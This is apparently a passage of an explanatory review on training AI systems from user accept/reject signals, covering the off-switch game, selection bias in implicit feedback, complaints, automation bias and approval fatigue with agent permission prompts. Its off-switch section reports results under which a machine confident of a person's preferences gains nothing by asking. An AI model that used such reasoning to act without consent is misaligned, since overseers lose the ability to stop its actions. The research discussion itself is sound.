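A product with hundreds of millions of requests a day can manage that, as long as users are somewhat attentive. With that volume, the developer can measure the acceptance rate for each kind of suggestion precisely, but can't tell which row of the table produced it. A richer record can help more because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, people also choose *how* to respond. A user who undoes an agent's edit could have corrected it or written a complaint, and their doing neither is further evidence about how bad the edit was.

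### The off-switch game

A coding agent that asks permission before running a command leaves the decision to a person who may be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine should do this. The machine can immediately take an action worth U to a person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If the action doesn't happen, the value is 0. The machine's objective is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

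A perfectly rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Asking therefore yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting at once always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Since the larger of U and 0 is never less than either one, asking cannot do worse in any individual case, and so it cannot do worse on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Even if the machine is almost certain that the action is good, asking is strictly better than both alternatives as long as there is some chance that U is positive and some chance that it is negative. Such a machine would also learn from being stopped, because a rational person's "no" shows that U was negative, though not by how much.

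For example, suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Acting without asking yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Asking a perfectly rational person first yields 0.7, because they stop every bad action.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking yields

0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.7 − e,

which is better than 0.4 only if e is below 0.3. The choice formula gives an error rate close to this limit. With b = 1, no cost and an outside option worth 0, a person misjudges an action worth +1 or −1 about 27% of the time, so asking yields 0.43 and barely pays.

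Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same formula to people who make mistakes. They find that the machine does better by asking when it is unsure what the person wants and the person's choices track value closely. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool meets neither condition, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A machine that is certain of U should ask only if the person never makes mistakes.

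### Different errors and missing information

People may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. In their analysis, the value of asking is

P(good) × P(allow | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allow | bad) × average loss.

In the example above, asking someone who never blocks a good action but catches only one bad action in ten yields 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.43, which still beats the 0.4 from acting at once. Asking someone who approves everything also yields 0.4. The limit of 0.3 therefore applies only when both kinds of error are equally common. If people mainly err by approving too much, as users of permission prompts may do, asking them will rarely block a useful action but will also add little protection.

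Higher stakes make the person's accuracy more important. If the bad outcome is worth −20 instead of −1, acting at once yields −5.3, so the best alternative to asking is to do nothing, which yields 0. With equal error rates, asking yields 0.7 − 6.7e, which is better than doing nothing only if the person errs less than about 10% of the time.

These calculations also assume that asking places no burden on the user. If answering the prompt reduces the user's utility by more than 0.03, it isn't worth consulting the person who catches one bad action in ten. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that once asking is a burden, a machine that is certain of the person's preferences should never ask, even if the person is perfectly rational.

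Benavoli and colleagues also study a machine that has to learn those preferences from the person's choices. In their simulations, the machine received 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to try something new, keep the status quo, or ask the person. Machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes asked, but one that stored only its best estimate of the person's values never did. This matters for accept-or-reject training because a standard reward model also produces a single score, with no measure of its uncertainty. In the study's model, an agent that simply maximised such a score would have no reason to consult a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

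Even a person who reasons perfectly can give misleading responses if the machine knows something they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. An assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

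| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the code is worth an average of −1, and a user with version 2.0 should accept, since it is worth an average of +2. This yields +1 overall. The user and assistant do better, getting 7/4, if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code.

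The example also shows how accept-or-reject responses can mislead training. When the assistant always asks, the user refuses older code worth +3 on version 1.0 and accepts older code worth −1 on version 2.0. The log therefore has the wrong label in two of the four cases, even though the user made the best possible decision each time given what they knew. Garber and colleagues show that always asking becomes optimal again if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. Partial communication is less dependable and can make it optimal for the assistant to ask less often.

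### Preferences and irrationality

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people's choices at least tend towards what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what an observer could infer without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and tries to work out the reward function and the planner from that.

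Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants. Their one-line proof is that, for any reward function, one can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose a programmer accepts code with a security hole. They may want secure code and have missed the problem, or they may want the hole. They may want only to press Tab at that moment, which they did. They may even want the opposite of everything they seem to want, and get every decision wrong. Each explanation fits everything the programmer does if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning an account of how the programmer turns wants into actions.

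The last of these has an exact counterpart in the choice formula, where changing the sign of both b and the net value leaves every acceptance probability the same. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that b is positive, meaning that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. The assumption is sensible, but developers can't establish it from any log of acceptances.

Scientists often choose between competing explanations by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because the trivial explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, and the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the trivial ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

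That conjecture is the weakest part of their case. If a person's wants and mistakes produce their behaviour, a full account of those wants and mistakes could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Physicists can also invent trivial explanations, such as a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet simplicity remains useful in physics. But this objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so a developer still needs some assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour.

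### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't see their result as a reason to despair. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions. The hope is that a few of these would be enough to infer the rest from data.

If the assumptions are true, choices can reveal a lot about what a person wants. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if people follow a choice formula like the one above, with a positive b, their choice probabilities determine the difference in value between any two options they compare. The data don't fix the zero point of the value scale, but ranking the options doesn't require one.

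People can be wrong about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people with the same goal but different beliefs, who therefore make different choices. The paper's method recovers the same reward function from both. However, the simulated people chose according to the same formula that the method used to interpret their choices, and a developer can't count on real users to do that.

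Xing shows that when the assumption of equal attention fails, the usual training method can rank answers wrongly even if the majorities are measured perfectly and all favor the better answer. The method ranks answers correctly if everyone pays equal attention to every comparison and has no default tendencies. But suppose that answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and that people pay ten times as much attention when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. In Xing's example, a majority still picks the better answer in every pair, but B beats C by a much wider margin than A does, and the fitted scores put B above A.

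Xing also used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models, to test the assumption that each option has a single score. If this assumption holds, margins should add up. When A beats B by 1 in log-odds and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the margins did not fit any set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The assumption is false for these votes, but fairly close to true. The misfit might not come from limited attention, since pooling different voters and questions can also cause it.

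Passing this test wouldn't show that the scores measure only value. If people favour familiar formats regardless of content, one score per answer can fit their choices perfectly while mixing familiarity with value. The test can't even be run on an accept-or-reject log, because the log compares each suggestion only with the outside option. It therefore contains no A–B–C loops in which the margins could fail to add up.

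Developers therefore have to judge case by case whether the assumptions hold. The assumptions look reasonable for a short completion, because the user knows roughly what they were about to type and can read the whole suggestion at a glance. They look much less reasonable for a long function with a subtle security flaw, where the difference in value is large but few users will notice it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower b wherever biases are likely to distort people's judgement, so that each response counts as weaker evidence. But to set b correctly, a developer needs an independent way to find out where people judge badly, such as checking their responses to code with known faults.

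## Are the responses too sparse and noisy to learn from?

Users don't respond to most of what an AI assistant writes. On Meta's chatbot, for example, they rarely leave hearts. A developer who trains on the log therefore has to decide how to count the messages that got no response.

### What silence hides

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study this problem using the example of people copying a chatbot's answers. They write the observed feedback as

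Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if they don't. T is 1 if the user is inclined to respond and 0 if they aren't. Y is 1 if the log contains a copy, which happens only when both Y* and T are 1. This gives four groups of users, and the log identifies only one of them:

| | Inclined to respond | Not inclined to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copy | No copy |
| Dislikes the answer | No copy | No copy |

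The *response propensity* is the probability that a user gives any visible response, whatever they think of the output. It varies with the type of answer, because people often copy facts into a document but rarely copy a friendly chat.

Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's answers to factual questions and copy half of the ones they like, so the log records a copy for 30% of these answers. Suppose they also like 90% of its conversational replies but copy only 5% of the ones they like, so the log records a copy for 4.5%. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would score the factual answers almost seven times as high, even though users like more of the conversational replies. This is an example of *selection bias*, a distortion that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from the rest.

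A single correction for all the silent cases wouldn't solve the problem. In this example, users liked 43% of the uncopied factual answers (30 of every 70) but 90% of the uncopied conversational replies (85.5 of every 95.5). Wang and colleagues point out that standard methods for data with missing negatives usually assume this percentage is the same everywhere.

The bias does the most damage when the model's choices affect how likely users are to copy an answer they find useful. If that likelihood depends only on the question, all possible answers to it lose the same share of their copies, and the best answer still gets the most. But if someone asks for advice, the model could reply conversationally or with a list of facts. The list would earn more reward just because people copy lists more often, so training would favour lists.

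This problem is smaller for code completions. A user who wants the suggested line normally has to press Tab to get it, so their approval is recorded unless they type the line out by hand.

### Filling in the missing labels

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, ImplicitRM, trains two models side by side. One estimates the probability q that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability t that the user is inclined to respond. A copied answer counts as liked. For an uncopied answer, ImplicitRM calculates the probability of each remaining group:

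- liked it, but not inclined to respond: q(1 − t) ÷ (1 − qt)
- disliked it, but inclined to respond: (1 − q)t ÷ (1 − qt)
- disliked it and not inclined to respond: (1 − q)(1 − t) ÷ (1 − qt)

With the factual answers above, q is 0.6 and t is 0.5, so the group probabilities are about 43%, 29% and 29%. The preference model then trains on each uncopied answer with a label of 43% liked and 57% disliked, instead of 100% disliked. The propensity model trains on a 29% chance that the user was inclined to respond. The updated models produce new group probabilities, and the process repeats.

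Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets that already contained ratings of each answer. They converted the ratings into likes and dislikes, hid some of the likes to imitate silence, and measured how well different methods recovered the original labels. Their measure was R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. Compared with treating silence as dislike, ImplicitRM raised R² from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, which rates helpfulness, and from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which rates how harmful an answer is. The gain was largest when most users were silent. On the third dataset, UltraFeedback, R² rose by about 0.65 when 10% of the liked answers got a response, and by 0.10 when 90% did.

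The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. They then tested both models on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An AI judge rated 93% of the larger model's answers as safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% after training with the simple reward model. For the smaller model, the figures were 98% and 91%.

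### What the correction takes for granted

The copying rate depends only on q × t. A developer would see a rate of 30% if users liked 60% of answers and copied half of those, if they liked 30% and copied them all, or if they liked every answer and copied 30%. If ImplicitRM's estimates start at any of these pairs, its updates leave them there on average. Its equations are also symmetric in the two models, so swapping their roles would fit the data equally well. Something other than the log has to separate preference from propensity, such as which patterns the two networks learn more easily.

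Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate from users' true preferences. But the proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct. To know those probabilities, a developer would need to know how often users like the answers they don't respond to, and that information is missing.

The experiments also left out the main difficulty, the contrast between factual answers and conversation, because Wang and colleagues hid likes at random, at the same rate for every kind of answer. With likes hidden this way, a simple reward model gives scores that are too low but in roughly the right order. Some of the improvement in R² may therefore come from raising the scores to the right level. The safety results suggest that the method also helps in other ways. The researchers trained the language models with GRPO,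 which compares answers to the same prompt, so scores that are too low by the same factor should do little harm.

Another test in the ImplicitRM paper raises doubts about the size of the gain. It used a version of ImplicitRM that assumes nobody likes an answer without saying so. According to the published equations, this version trains its preference model exactly as the simple method does. Yet its R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.65 or 0.68 (the paper's text and table disagree), while the simple method scored 0.55. Roughly half of the reported improvement therefore seems to have some other cause, such as different training settings.

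ImplicitRM also assumes that users like whatever they copy. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception, and a person might also copy an answer to show a colleague how bad it is. The assumption is especially doubtful for safety training, because someone who asks a chatbot for malware would presumably copy the malware and ignore a refusal. The "likes" in PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, were ratings of harm.

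### Adding information from outside the log

Thumbs up and thumbs down record dislikes as well as likes, but the same totals can still result from very different levels of satisfaction. Suppose that 1.6% of answers get a thumbs up and 2% get a thumbs down. Users may like 80% of the answers, with 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leaving a rating. They may also like about 44% of the answers, with 3.6% of each group leaving a rating.

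Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe the problem as having two equations for three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two response rates. They simulated a system in which 62% of answers were good but only 26% of the ratings were positive. Statistical corrections that relied on the ratings alone missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points. They then added the rough assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. This brought the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

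The assumptions can also make the estimate worse. When the simulated satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the uncorrected one by 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real product whose positive ratings rose from 34% to 83% after correction, but they don't report an independent check of the higher figure.

Developers could instead collect more information about silent users, who still scroll and move the mouse. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers who asked chatbots 1,336 questions. In 695 cases, the workers chose between two answers shown side by side. Models given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. Knowing how far someone had read helped, because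 people tended to finish answers they liked. Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and an AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that used mouse but not eye movements raised it by 0.35. Training on the workers' own stated choices raised it by only 0.11. The researchers think the predictions helped more because they came with a level of confidence, which let training give clear cases more weight. Adding eye movements made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from understanding the workers better.

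Casual chatbot users may also behave differently from these workers, who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. Chang and colleagues warn that results like theirs could encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Suggestions that nobody sees

Some of a filter's mistakes last much longer than others when a developer trains each new version on responses to the suggestions the previous one showed. Suppose a filter shows a suggestion when it estimates at least a 15% chance of acceptance, as an early version of Copilot did with a similar score. If the filter estimates 40% for a kind of suggestion that users accept only 5% of the time, users will reject most of them, and the developer will have the data to correct the estimate. But if it estimates 5% for a kind that users would accept 40% of the time, it hides them all, and the developer gets no responses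 with which to correct the estimate. After several rounds of training, the filter may no longer show bad suggestions but still hide many good ones.

The log can also misrepresent the suggestions that users do see. If a filter shows long suggestions only when it is very confident, the long suggestions in the log will have a high acceptance rate. A model trained on that log may overestimate how much users like long suggestions in general.

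Statisticians often correct for selection bias by giving extra weight to cases that had a low chance of appearing in the data. This doesn't work for suggestions that had no chance of appearing, so the developer has to show users some of them, for example a small random sample. Chang and colleagues note that the reward model in their mouse-tracking method needs a person's mouse or eye movements as input, so developers must go further and show users new answers in every round of training.

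### Are written complaints a better signal?

Chatbot users often give written feedback, but mostly on answers they want changed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to classify users' messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried an earlier request again and included some feedback, such as a clarification or correction. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise.

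Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call it a noisy signal. They studied two collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from a website where people compare chatbots. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Simply training a model to give the answers users praise may therefore weaken its safeguards.

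Liu and colleagues then used KTO to train two models, Vicuna and Mistral, to produce more of the answers that drew praise and fewer of those that drew complaints. Vicuna's score on WildBench, a test of difficult requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Mistral's score started much lower but rose, especially with the WildChat data.

These results may partly reflect mistakes in the labels. An AI model classified messages as praise, complaints or neither, and its labels matched those of human annotators 55% of the time on fully labelled conversations. Only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were actually praise.

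Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from the original question alone, and trained Vicuna and Mistral on the results. With the WildChat data, using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 for Vicuna and from 5.8 to 6.3 for Mistral. But it lowered scores on WildBench, from 28.0 to 23.4 for Vicuna and from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral.

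WildBench requests are long and detailed, and Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions it has. In their comparison, the model that was given the complaint was also given the faulty answer, so some of the difference may come from copying that answer's faults.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the models the faulty answer both with and without the user's complaint. They also removed complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a request for a pasta recipe to be vegan when the original question hadn't mentioned it. An AI model classified only 48% of the complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Both models fixed many more problems when given the remaining complaints, and the small model gained more.

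Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated feedback because AI judges often miss the improvement it brings. In their tests on real conversations, a strong judge preferred the revision that the large model made without the user's complaint in 55% of cases, and the one made with it in only 33%. Revisions made with feedback changed the content more, while the others had a larger share of style changes, so the researchers suspect that the judge favours style.

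Judges also seem to miss the errors that models fail to fix. The researchers asked the large model to judge pairs of answers in which only one had fixed a known error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without feedback, but only 72% of the time when it had needed feedback.

This is a good reason to doubt the automated scores in Liu and colleagues' study, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers but didn't train a model on the feedback. Also, judges that overlook some corrections may not explain a difference as large as Mistral's 20 points on WildBench.

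Jin and colleagues' results suggest that complaints are most useful for serving the people who make them. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. They also gave it a summary of each user's preferences. An AI judge with access to users' earlier conversations then compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the users' comments, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used them. The comments account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval, a general test that ignores individual users, the comments made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%).

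The training also depended heavily on removing bad data. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored worse than the original answer. Training on users' comments raised scores by 23.4 points on the test based on individual users and 17.7 points on general tests with this filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. A developer who wants to learn from complaints therefore needs another way to judge which ones to follow.

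### What "wrong" adds without a reason

To measure how much the detail in feedback matters, Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. An AI model then wrote feedback in the style of a user, with three levels of detail. Because the researchers knew what each error was, they could check the corrections more reliably than in real conversations. The table shows how often each model fixed the error:

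| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Saying only "wrong" provided about a third of the benefit of explaining how to fix the error. But it didn't help with every kind of error. When the answer reversed cause and effect, the large model fixed the error 80% of the time after the feedback "wrong" and 85% of the time with no feedback, although this comparison used only about 100 questions.

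Being told only "wrong" seems to add little to the large model's score because that model already fixes most errors by itself. Of the errors that each model would otherwise have missed, this feedback let the large model fix about 25% and the small model about 20%, so the more capable model still benefited. However, the simulated users complained only about real errors. A programmer may reject correct code because it arrived at the wrong moment or because they wanted to write it differently, and a model that treats the rejection as "wrong" would then look for a mistake that isn't there.

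## Why do people accept bad suggestions and reject good ones?

People often accept suggestions for reasons that have little to do with their quality. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write a short opinion piece about social media's effect on society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an AI assistant suggested a continuation. The researchers had instructed the assistant to take one side, which made its influence easier to see. Right afterwards, each writer watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking when the suggestions appeared.

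Most writers accepted text because they agreed with it, but their standard for agreement was often low. One accepted sentences just because they didn't contradict the writer's point. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong".

Writers also admired how the suggestions were worded. One thought the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic, and "started believing in it" for that reason. But the assistant used a version of GPT-3, an early language model that could write fluently even when it was wrong, so its fluent writing was poor evidence of expertise.

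A third reason was to save effort, since judging a finished sentence is easier than composing one. Finally, some writers treated a suggestion as a draft to edit, or as "more like a default" to keep unless they objected. They felt in control because they could change the text later, though their edits usually kept its main idea. Bhat and colleagues think this partly reflects *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

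Trust also grew with use. Two writers read the first few suggestions in full, then began pressing Tab to accept suggestions before they had finished reading them. A log would record their early and late acceptances identically.

These interviews show that some people have these reasons, but not how common each one is. People may also misjudge their own motives, and these writers lost nothing by submitting a mediocre essay.

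Suggestions saved people less effort than it may have seemed. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, with and without an assistant. With an assistant, AI text made up about 31% of the average essay, but people finished only about 7.5% sooner (roughly 250 seconds against 269). Reading and judging the suggestions took up much of the time people saved on typing.

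### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers also spend a lot of time checking suggestions. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers short coding tasks to do with Copilot. The programmers then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled each moment with one of 12 activities. They had accepted 34% of the suggestions. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

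Copilot users sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it properly and looked at it afterwards. This can be sensible, because Copilot showed suggestions in plain grey until the user accepted them, then displayed them in the colours that make code easier to read. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time, and a line may only make sense together with the next few. For example, it might suggest a line that uses a function called "cost" before suggesting the function itself.

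The programmers applied this label 61 times, in sessions with about 350 acceptances. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. An edited suggestion may still have saved time, but the difference shows that some acceptances mean little more than that the programmer wanted to look at the suggestion.

The time users take to accept a suggestion is also a misleading measure of how carefully they check it. For suggestions that users checked after accepting, this time averaged about 3 seconds, but the total rose to 15 seconds with the later checking included. An AI developer who treats quick acceptances as a sign of carelessness would therefore also flag users who check thoroughly after pressing Tab.

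### Feeling faster and being faster

Even people who check carefully can misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

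| Effect of allowing AI | Time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and three-quarters of them reported reading every line. Over half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

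One possible reason such selective developers still lose time is that they decide whether to accept code only after writing the prompt and waiting for the answer. Rejecting the code won't bring that time back, so they may be right to accept code that took longer to obtain than it would have taken to write. In that case, acceptance is a good guide to whether the code is worth keeping, but not to whether the tool saved time.

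The trial can't show how many acceptances were mistakes, because the researchers timed whole tasks and did not rate each suggestion. Some developers found working with AI less effortful, so they may have been willing to give up some speed. That would make their acceptances reasonable, but it wouldn't explain why they thought they had worked faster.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Developers from the first trial needed 18% less time per task with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Newer models have brought further gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude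 Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson from the first trial than the slowdown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the *value* of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Without measurements of the respondents' actual work, nobody can tell how far they overestimated.

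### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission before every command gives its user a reason to say yes quickly, because the work stops until they answer. As the requests add up, the user may pay less attention to each one, a problem called approval fatigue.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve well over 90% of its permission requests. They may be tired of reading them, or they may read every request and find almost nothing to object to. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Users reject a far larger share of the agent's plans, so they are willing to refuse some things, but a plan also leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command.

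A developer could look for fatigue by checking whether users approve similar requests faster and more often as a long session goes on. A more direct test would be to include a few harmless requests that any attentive user should refuse.

Repeated requests can also make people more likely to say no. A tired doctor might override a computer alert just to get back to the patient, even if its advice is good. But a high override rate, like the one for the kidney-disease alerts described earlier, doesn't show how often doctors are wrong to override an alert, because some of those doctors had already done what the alert recommended. Finding out would require reviewing each patient's case.

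### Good suggestions at bad moments

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends partly on what they are doing when it appears. Mozannar and colleagues compared acceptance rates according to the programmer's activity just before each suggestion:

| Activity just before the suggestion | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a suggestion | 58% |
| Checking a suggestion | 56% |
| Writing new code | 31% |
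| Writing instructions for Copilot | 22% |
| Editing their own code | 17% |

Some of these differences may reflect the quality of the suggestions. A programmer halfway through writing instructions hasn't yet told Copilot what they want, so the suggestion may well be wrong. The programmers often reworded their instructions until they got something useful, and 81% of these attempts included an accepted suggestion. But a programmer concentrating on their own code may reject a good suggestion without reading it.

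In later work on when to show suggestions, Mozannar and colleagues used the same data to predict whether a programmer would accept one. Adding the programmer's activity to the model raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. This probably overstates how much the activity matters, because one of the activity labels, "accepts now and plans to check later", already includes the acceptance. Still, product logs normally don't record what the programmer was doing.

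People can also reject suggestions they think are good. One writer in Bhat and colleagues' study called a suggestion "fine" but preferred to make the point in their own words. Others turned down text because it described experiences they hadn't had, or because it seemed unoriginal. These rejections reflect real preferences about authorship, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the text.

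A visible mistake can make people distrust later suggestions as well. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Three of the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study also turned against the assistant, but because its opinions or style didn't suit them. One of them, a trained writer, began typing quickly so the assistant wouldn't have time to interrupt.

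This kind of distrust is hard to correct. Someone who wrongly rejects a suggestion just writes the code themselves and may never learn that the suggestion would have worked, whereas someone who wrongly accepts one may discover the mistake when the program fails. If the tool improves, users may keep rejecting its suggestions because of errors an older version made.

### What an acceptance proves

An example with invented numbers shows how little an acceptance can reveal. Suppose that 90% of an agent's suggestions are good, and that users accept 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, they would respond as follows:

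| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| Rejected | 45 | 20 | 65 |

A suggestion has a 90% chance of being good before the user responds. An acceptance raises that chance to only 91.4% (855 ÷ 935), and a rejection lowers it to 69% (45 ÷ 65).

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, and is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the suggestion is good divided by the chance that it is bad:

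odds after accepting = odds before × P(accept | good) ÷ P(accept | bad).

Here an acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A rejection multiplies them by the ratio of the two rejection rates, 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25.

Careless approval could produce these numbers. Suppose a user reads one suggestion in five and accepts the rest unread. When they do read, they catch every bad suggestion but also reject a quarter of the good ones. They would accept 95% of good suggestions and 80% of bad ones, as in the table. All 65 rejections would come from suggestions they had read, but only 135 of the 935 acceptances would. The other 800 would contain no information about quality.

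Now suppose that the same person uses an editor that records every unread suggestion as a rejection. They would accept 135 suggestions, all of them good. The 865 rejections would include 765 good suggestions, so a rejection would lower the chance that a suggestion was good only from 90% to 88%. The person reads just as often and judges just as well in both products, but what the responses reveal is reversed:

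| Unread suggestions count as | Chance good if accepted | Chance good if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 91% | 69% |
| Rejected | 100% | 88% |

A response tends to be more informative when it differs from what an inattentive user would do. An inattentive user would accept permission requests, and agent edits that stay in place unless somebody undoes them, so rejections are usually more informative there. Acceptances are usually more informative for code completions, which an inattentive user would reject. But even in an editor, acceptances are weaker evidence when people accept code before checking it or trust the tool too much.

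A rejection can be informative and still be a poor label. In the first version of the example, bad suggestions were much more common among the rejected suggestions than among the accepted ones. But more than two-thirds of the rejected suggestions were good, so a developer who treated every rejected suggestion as bad would usually be wrong.

### When more data helps

Careless acceptance doesn't necessarily push training in the wrong direction. The users in the example still accept 95% of good suggestions and 80% of bad ones, so training on their responses would favour good suggestions on average. If they read every suggestion, they would accept 75% of the good ones and none of the bad ones. Reading only one in five shrinks the gap from 75 percentage points to 15, so the developer mainly needs more responses, roughly 25 times as many to measure the smaller gap with the same relative precision.

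More data doesn't solve the problem when a developer uses the acceptance rate to decide whether to show a suggestion. Users accept 80% of the bad suggestions, so with Cursor's example threshold of 25%, a model would learn to show even those.

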